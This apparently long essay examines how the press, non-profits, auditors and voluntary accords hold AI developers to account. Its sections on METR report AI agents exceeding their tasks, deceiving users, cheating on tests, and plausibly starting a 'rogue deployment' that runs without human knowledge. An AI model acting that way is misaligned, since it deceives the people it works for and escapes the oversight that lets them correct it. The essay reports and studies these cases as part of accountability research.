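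Evidence from other industries gives little reason to rely on competitors as a check. In Dyck and colleagues' data, clients and competitors together were the first to reveal only 4.6% of the frauds that outsiders or employees exposed. AI companies also increasingly share information that the public does not have. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish its framework for vetting new models, leaving the details to a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company in such a group may hesitate to criticise another member in public.

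### The White House accord

President Trump nevertheless presented mutual restraint as a reason not to regulate. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

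1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

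This is a sensible design for a single company. An outside auditor may catch what an internal team misses, and a board committee lets both report problems to someone other than the managers they are criticising. But the company chooses everyone involved, so the layers are less independent than they look. If managers hide the same test results from the internal team, the auditor and the directors, all three may miss the problem, which would be a common-cause failure in the earlier arithmetic.

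Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the accord's four points provides for this. Google gets no right to inspect Anthropic's models, for example, and Meta cannot block a release by OpenAI. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could spread good methods quickly, but they could also make it easier for rivals to agree on what not to disclose. Nvidia has an additional conflict of interest, because it sells chips to the other signatories and earns more when they build faster.

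Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. He argued that the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong. That threat is real when customers can see a failure and trace it to one developer, but weak when a fault stays secret. Some of the promises were also old. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that in July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised the White House to carry out internal and external security testing and share information about risks.

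Trump suggested that a board of about ten people might oversee the industry, but named no members. A board that Trump appointed would need some independence from the companies. Some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

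Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Rugaber and colleagues report that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm. Amodei called the accord "a start". It could become one if lawmakers turn its steps into law, which the text says they may eventually want to do. Until then, its main use is as a public standard that reporters, investors and attorneys general can hold the signatories to.

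### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than the accord requires by giving an outside body the final say on some of its decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. It only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations, though a Board committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about them.

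Meta funds the Board through a trust, which it set up with $130 million in 2019. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for a single unwelcome ruling, but the Board needs Meta's goodwill in the long run because no one else contributes. The Board's membership has become more independent because it now recruits its own members. It has 21 members, who between them come from every inhabited continent.

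The difference between binding rulings and advice matters most when Meta changes its policies. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on what people could post. A founding member of the Board publicly denounced the change, but the Board had no power to reverse it. It could still order Meta to restore or remove individual posts under the new rules.

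An AI version would have to rule on the release of models. Restoring a deleted video costs Meta almost nothing, but a developer that held back a new model could lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors. Few companies would accept such a body unless their rivals did too, or the law required it. The Just Security essay also proposes that the body act before harm occurs and draw its money from an industry-wide fund instead of from one company. That would stop a single developer from cutting off its funding, though the industry as a whole could still try to underfund it.

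## What can the press check?

Reporters restrain companies indirectly, by giving people who have some power over those companies a reason to use it. Customers can leave, staff can threaten to quit, investors can hold back money, and officials can demand records or write laws. A newspaper can't order Meta to restore a post, as Meta's Oversight Board can, let alone stop the release of an AI model.

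For the press to check an AI company, someone with inside knowledge usually has to be willing to talk or hand over documents. The reporter then has to confirm that the material is genuine, often by asking other insiders and then the company. After publication, somebody with power over the company has to care enough to act. The company may also change course as soon as a reporter asks for comment, because it knows the public will soon find out.

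Sometimes the source is a user. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* In May 2024, Google's new AI search answers suggested that people add glue to pizza sauce. A post about it spread on social media, news outlets picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. Faults inside a company are much harder to expose.

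### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks resigned, and at first said little about why. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May, revealed one reason former staff were so quiet. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

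OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, but said he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees in writing that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed the exit documents, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released most of them from the ban on criticism, but not those whose ban also bound the company.

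The provision dated from 2019, and an OpenAI executive told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before the story. Publicity therefore seems to have made OpenAI act faster on a problem it already knew about.

Officials took longer to act. In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to act against OpenAI's confidentiality agreements (ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). On 1 August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for records, citing two *Washington Post* articles. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) traces the bill partly to the controversy over the exit agreements.

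More than two years after Piper's story, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass such a law. It also recommends that the law explicitly prohibit threats to employees' equity, since the existing bills are unclear on this. Bullock and Arnold note that Grassley's bill would probably not protect people who go to the media.

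### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz obtained a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told its staff and contractors what its chatbots could say. On 14 August he reported that the rules let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information and help a user make the racist argument that Black people are less intelligent (reprinted in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the document called such answers acceptable, though not necessarily ideal.

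Meta confirmed that the document was real. It had deleted the passages about flirting with children earlier that month, after Reuters sent it questions but before the story was published. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records and produce them for Congress, in the *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025).

By the end of August Meta had announced further restrictions. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that teenagers would be able to talk only to chatbot characters focused on education and creativity. A Meta spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes". Reporters can only ask companies how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, but the Federal Trade Commission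 can require an answer, and in September it ordered Meta, OpenAI and several other companies to provide one.

Both stories rested on documents that any reader could understand and that the companies could not disown. This comes close to Cameron and Gordon's standard for a useful alarm, that people can verify it with almost no effort. It also helped that the first fixes were easy. The companies only had to delete a clause or a paragraph, so neither case shows that the press can make a developer hold back a profitable model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it did so after its own tests.

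### A game with four kinds of player

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally when reporting leads to safer AI. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs than their own. The "commentators" in the model are journalists and other opinion leaders. The table gives the values used in many of the runs.

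| Player | Choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Follow the commentator's advice, or never adopt AI | 4 from a safe product, 0.8 from an unsafe one | None |
| Developer | Build a safe product or an unsafe one | 4 if the user adopts it | 0.5 for safety; a fine of 1.5 if an effective regulator catches an unsafe product |
| Commentator | Investigate, or guess | Reputation for correct advice (varied) | Cost of investigating (0.5 or 5); lost reputation for wrong advice |
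| Regulator | Enforce the rules, or not | 4 if the user adopts; 1 for catching an unsafe developer | Cost of enforcing (varied) |

An investigation in this model always finds the truth, while a guess is wrong half the time. When commentators cover developers and users follow their advice, a developer earns the following:

| | Commentator investigates | Commentator guesses, regulator enforces | Commentator guesses, regulator does not |
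|---|---|---|---|
| Safe product | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe product | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |

When commentators investigate AI products, developers benefit from making them safe even without a regulator, because users reject a product once they know it is unsafe. If commentators only guess and regulators do nothing, developers do better by neglecting safety.

Whether commentators bother to investigate depends on what a mistake would cost them. Let *y* be the share of users who follow their advice, *p* the chance that a guess is wrong, *b* the reputation they gain by being right, *w* the reputation they lose by being wrong, and *k* the cost of investigating. A wrong guess costs them both the gain they missed and the loss they suffered, so investigating pays when

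*y* × *p* × (*b* + *w*) > *k*

Suppose all users follow the advice, guesses are wrong half the time and *w* is 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive *b*. If it costs 5, *b* has to exceed 9, or 19 if only half the users follow the advice. If no users follow it, investigating is never worthwhile. If unsafe products also do users more harm than good, everyone can get stuck in a state where commentators don't investigate, users don't adopt AI, developers don't invest in safety and regulators don't enforce.

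Reliable reporting on developers also removes the regulator's reason to act. The regulator gets its payoff of 4 whenever users adopt a product. Since commentators have already warned users off the unsafe products, it saves money by not enforcing anything. Balabanova and colleagues see this as a way for the media to stand in for regulation in places that have none. But it resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. If newsrooms later ran out of money for investigations, no working regulator could take over.

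The incentives change when commentators investigate regulators instead, and users adopt AI only if they hear that the regulator is doing its job. A lax regulator then gets nothing, so it does better by enforcing the rules as long as enforcement costs less than 4. A safe developer earns 3.5, compared with 2.5 for an unsafe one after its fine. Safe development can last here only if the fine is larger than the extra cost of safety and commentators still find it worthwhile to investigate. American state laws cap fines for a first violation at $1 million, which may well be less than the extra cost of safety for a large developer.

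#### What the language models did

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. Each model received a description of its role and a list of payoffs, then chose "Option A" or "Option B" once, without talking to the others.

The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. When there was no reward, a larger penalty for being wrong made them more likely to investigate. Contrary to the game theory's prediction, the models playing regulators mostly did not enforce the rules, even when commentators were investigating them. Developers also chose unsafe products more often than predicted when commentators watched only the regulators.

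This is a small reason to prefer reporting on the companies themselves. But the runs are better evidence of how two models respond to a list of payoffs than of how editors or officials behave. With only one round, for example, nobody could build or lose a reputation.

#### How accurate does reporting have to be?

The follow-up by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, largely the same team, removed the regulator and let reporters make mistakes. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for a careful outlet that is right with probability *q*, or follow a free outlet that is right half the time. It follows from their payoffs that building safely earns a developer more only if the share of users who follow the careful outlet exceeds

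*c* / ((2*q* − 1) × *r*)

where *c* is the extra cost of safety and *r* is what the developer earns when someone adopts its product. With their standard values of 0.1 for *c* and 0.4 for *r*, an outlet that is right 90% of the time needs about 31% of users to follow it. At 70% accuracy it needs 62.5%. At 60% even a monopoly would not be enough.

In this model, users also stop paying for careful reporting once most products are safe, and they adopt everything. Developers then start building unsafe products, which makes careful reporting valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from nearly 1.2 million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to a state where developers build only unsafe products and users adopt nothing. A version with smaller populations and some random changes of strategy could escape this state.

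Both models leave out a good deal. In both, unsafe AI harms only the people who choose to use it, so the models don't cover someone whose computer an AI agent breaks into. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets are biased to varying degrees and that people hear from many of them at once. Neither model includes a company that hides evidence or a source who is afraid to talk. In the four-player game, anyone who pays for an investigation learns the truth, but money alone would not have got Vox the exit agreements. The commentators also never depend on developers for income.

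### What happened when local newspapers closed

Better evidence comes from real companies, though not from AI. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. Their data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 factories, shops and other sites belonging to listed companies. The violations included unsafe workplaces, pollution and fraud.

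The study measured how each site's record changed between the three years before a newspaper closed and the three years after, and compared this with the change over the same period at sites where no newspaper had closed. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. For the average site, the extra penalties came to about 0.95% of sales. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious.

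The rise in misconduct after newspapers closed was concentrated at companies that local newspapers had covered heavily, and in counties with only one newspaper. That pattern is hard to explain by the economy alone, although a declining local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to break rules. Heese and colleagues also studied closures caused by the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but didn't directly affect how factories behaved. Those closures were also followed by more misconduct.

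The data include only violations that an agency caught and punished. If newspapers had also been helping agencies find violations, the true increase was probably larger.

In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, journalists said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could to some extent replace local oversight. They should be able to do so for the leading AI developers, which national reporters follow closely. They are less likely to notice when a hospital or police force uses a faulty AI system in a town with no reporter.

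### What reporters miss

The press has the most trouble checking models that a company has not released, because reporters need either a leak or the company's cooperation. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called documents like Meta's chatbot rules some of the best available evidence of how chatbots should behave, and regretted that companies keep them secret.

A reporter who obtains a leak may still struggle to judge it. Lawyers and general readers will understand a contract that threatens people's equity in much the same way, but a test in which a model appears to deceive its developer may mean little or a great deal, depending on how the developer set it up. Reporters can ask experts, but many of the best-informed work for AI companies or groups that campaign about AI.

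Attention also goes to the most shocking or funny faults. The advice to put glue on pizza got attention, though few people would have followed it. Meta's rules on false medical information could have affected adults as well as children, but Hawley's letter opened with the romantic chats, and the changes Meta announced were for teenagers. Protecting children was a good place to start, but less striking faults might never make the news.

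### Who pays for the reporting?

Investigations are expensive, and many newspapers have less money to pay for them. Heese and colleagues cite figures showing that the circulation of American local newspapers fell by almost half over two decades. They also describe earlier research that found local newspapers, which got about 60% of their revenue from advertising, wrote too favourably about local companies that could advertise with them.

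Licensing deals could create a similar dependence on AI companies, which pay publishers for the right to use their articles to train models or answer questions. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one with OpenAI in May 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is around $50 million a year, about 0.5% of the group's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion. A smaller publisher might find such income much harder to give up.

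Vox's parent company announced its own deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, 12 days after Piper's first story. Reuters agreed a deal with Meta in October 2024, ten months before it published Meta's chatbot rules. The money evidently did not stop Reuters from publishing the rules, but nobody outside a newsroom can count the stories its editors decided not to pursue. A publisher can also have a financial reason to be hostile to AI companies. *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright since December 2023.

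Readers might also reasonably worry that some grant-makers favour alarming stories about AI and others favour reassuring ones. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to cover AI at established news outlets, with support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of work on AI safety. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Even the four-player game came out of a workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

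News organisations usually protect their coverage with an editorial firewall, a rule that keeps owners, advertisers and funders out of decisions about what to publish. Reuters's story on Meta is a good example of a firewall working. Disclosing financial ties alongside a story also helps readers judge it. But a firewall can't protect the newsroom's budget if an offended company doesn't renew its deal, so it works best for publishers with several sources of income.

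Specialist reporters cope better with secrecy and technical difficulty. Over years on one subject, they learn which documents matter, and insiders learn whom they can trust. Before joining Reuters, Horwitz led *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of the documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook. He and Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on Meta, which included a story about the company's own forecast that advertising for scams and prohibited products would bring in a tenth of its revenue in 2024 (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Piper had been interviewing OpenAI's leaders since 2019. Specialists may also be tempted to go easy on a company to keep their access, although the stories on Meta and OpenAI show little sign of that.

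## What can non-profit organisations and outside researchers check?

Non-profit organisations and university researchers can often check a claim that an AI model deceives its users by running the model themselves, whereas a reporter usually has to ask an expert how strong the evidence is. Testing is only part of their work, and every part depends on something that others control.

| Kind of work | What it needs | Who controls that |
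|---|---|---|
| Testing models | An ordinary account for models on sale; special access for unreleased models and records of their reasoning | The developer |
| Auditing a developer's conduct | Internal documents and interviews with staff | The developer, unless a law or contract gives the auditor a right to them |
| Tracking promises and incidents | Published policies, safety reports and news | Mostly the developer, which decides what to publish beyond the legal minimum |
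| Campaigning | Public support, and an official with power over the company | The official, who can ignore the campaign |
| Going to court | A client with a legal claim, then the company's documents | The judge |

A company can most easily block testing and auditing, which also reveal the most about it. Outsiders can do the rest without its consent.

### Does naming a company make it improve?

Some of the best evidence comes from facial analysis software. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well commercial programs could tell the gender of people in photographs. They named the three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found that all three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

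Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the software as it stood in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also added two companies to the second audit. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

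Five companies make a small sample, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving from a worse start. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own earlier work. But the method had a second trial when Amazon also released an update after being named in the follow-up. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that gender classification became the task on which Amazon and Microsoft had the smallest gaps between groups.

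*Saving Face* treats this success as a warning too, because companies may improve their systems only on the tasks that someone has publicly tested. A chatbot's developer could do the same by training a model to pass a well-known safety test. Researchers can make that harder by keeping some of their tests secret, but then others cannot easily check the results.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. Only some audits led to a concrete change such as a redesigned product or a ban. Academics often diagnosed a problem without going further. Among their studies of particular products and models, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. The academic audits with the most visible effects named their targets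 publicly, and news outlets, activists and regulators then took up the findings.

Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges, had some of the clearest results. Birhane and colleagues credit its work with helping to reverse the use of an algorithm that set school-leavers' exam grades and to halt another that sorted visa applications. This comparison favours groups that work in public, since a consultancy's confidential audit may lead to a repair that nobody hears about. Even so, Foxglove's record fits Bovens's view that a body without sanctions needs the backing of a more powerful one.

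Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company they audit. Auditors hired by the company are "internal", even if they work for a separate firm, and those without a contract are "external". External auditors can choose their own questions, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation. Internal auditors get better access, but the company may not want to hear bad news.

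### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much that conflict of interest matters. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than the cost of taking the readings.

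For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years at 473 plants, randomly assigning half of them to a new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the work |
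| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced visits, with a 20% chance for each reading |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the existing system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the true ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The new system closed at least half of that gap. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

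Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the arrangement was more at fault than the people. This finding is useful for AI, where arguments about evaluators easily turn into disputes over whether particular people are honest. The audits that Illinois will require resemble the old Gujarat system in the most important respect, because the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The state could instead collect fees from all large developers, assign the auditors itself, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

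Rechecks have to be frequent or the penalties heavy. Suppose an auditor gains *G* by filing a false report and loses *L* if a recheck exposes it. With a recheck one time in five, lying pays whenever

*G* > 0.2 × *L*

so the loss has to be at least five times the gain. For an AI evaluator, the gain from going easy on a leading developer might be years of access to its unreleased models, which would take a large penalty to outweigh.

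Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so they could not say how much each contributed, and they warned against assuming the same results in other industries. AI differs in at least two ways. First, different teams can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but those testing a model for deception may disagree because they set up the test differently. Second, Gujarat's regulator punished the worst polluters, sometimes by closing them, which gave factories a reason to care about an honest report. An accurate AI audit would have less effect where the regulator can do little about a bad result.

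### Scorecards and broken promises

Outsiders can grade a company on what it publishes, even without inside access. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and an optional company survey. The overall score is the average of their grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

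| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The index's broad groups are more credible than its decimal scores. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven panellists agreed. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments, so a company that lobbies against regulation may lose marks for it. The index therefore partly measures how far companies agree with the people who run it, though some readers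 will think it fair to deduct marks for such lobbying.

The institute hopes that bad grades will embarrass companies into improving, but there is little sign of this so far. Meta moved up two places, but the same edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had anything durable to replace them.

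Researchers can also check whether a company keeps its promises, a narrower question that can produce a very different score. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues graded companies' public conduct against eight promises from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%. A company that made modest promises can do well on that test and badly on the index.

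The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, looks for individual breaches and lists them on its Watchtower website. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, describes several. The clearest case involves xAI, whose framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

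A breach is harder to establish when the rule is in words. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability, which would make the condition very hard for anyone to check.

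The Midas Project raised this concern without inside access, but settling the dispute was up to California's attorney general, whose office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. If so, a watchdog could prove that Anthropic had broken the detailed policy without proving that it had broken the law.

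### METR's count of agent incidents

The evaluator METR lists occasions when AI agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 entries by June 2026. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

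The number of incidents does not measure how often agents misbehave. METR chose 18 of the most interesting incidents from its own tests, which had turned up more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post), and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic's models may well be no worse than others, since a company that publishes nothing about its agents would contribute no public cases.

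METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. It used one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, to grade how serious each incident was within broad categories. This saves time, but it is an odd choice because many of the incidents involve Claude. The list is most useful as a set of examples that other developers can look for in their own records. To calculate how often incidents happen, every developer would have to count them in the same way and report how much work its agents had done.

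### How campaigners and officials changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's restructuring shows what non-profits can achieve when an official has power over the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Its non-profit board later controlled a large business. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control, partly to attract investors.

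Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone. She opened a review in October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities there, was also investigating. According to Fortune, OpenAI needed approval from both and had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round.

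On 9 April 2025 about 60 non-profits and labour groups petitioned Bonta to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* says they wanted him to halt the conversion until he had valued the non-profit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

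The two officials let a revised plan go ahead in October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what they got in return:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
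- The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

The campaigners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, calls itself "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). This is hard to verify because both reviews were under way before the petition, and former employees and Elon Musk were also fighting the plan. OpenAI's mention of civic leaders suggests that the campaign helped, but the company had much more reason to listen because two officials could block the deal. The campaigners did not get the transfer to independent charities that they had asked for.

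On paper, OpenAI's non-profit has strong control over the business. Fortune noted in July 2026 that a special class of share would let the non-profit keep choosing the company's board even if it sold its 26% stake. Its control in practice is less certain. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because the non-profit had never been seen to impose its values. The non-profit's board did try in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but failed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the boards of the non-profit and the company share all but one member, although the agreement with Delaware required a second separate director within a year.

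In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The trial had given campaigners documents that they had not obtained through their petition.

Non-profits can also bring cases if they have a client who has suffered harm. Meetali Jain's group, Tech Justice Law, helped to represent Megan Garcia against Character.AI, and Jain is also a lawyer in the group's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The complaint argues that OpenAI sold a defective product and failed to warn users. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that campaigners had fought to keep in charge.

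### Access, donors and shared staff

Non-profits also depend on others for money and access. METR has relied on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, which avoids the worst of the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. But it has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, and it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

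Donors can influence which questions a group asks, even if they never interfere with the answers. Much of the Future of Life Institute's money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. An endowment that large makes it hard for an AI company to intimidate the institute, but it also lets the institute continue its work even if nobody else finds it useful. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and its panel later gave his company xAI a failing grade.

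Legal demands can strain small non-profits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI's non-profit has sent subpoenas to non-profit critics during litigation over OpenAI's restructuring. A court may find such demands legitimate, but a group with a handful of staff still has to pay a lawyer to answer them.

The people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked for the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Former insiders know where to look and whom to ask, and may be more willing than most to disbelieve a company's account. But they may also share the company's assumptions and overlook the same faults.

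### Should evaluators cooperate or demand access?

The best argument for cooperation is that it let METR investigate a risk that an outsider with an ordinary account could not. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

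The companies also had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had given them one. METR thinks the process worked partly because staff at each company put a lot of effort into it. A company that cooperates only because it has to might hand over the documents without explaining them.

Critics can cite METR itself, which acknowledges that it did not design the exercise to provide "robust accountability". Companies could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and they could remove or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned such removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. To protect its relationships, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although comparison seems to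 have prompted the makers of facial analysis software to act.

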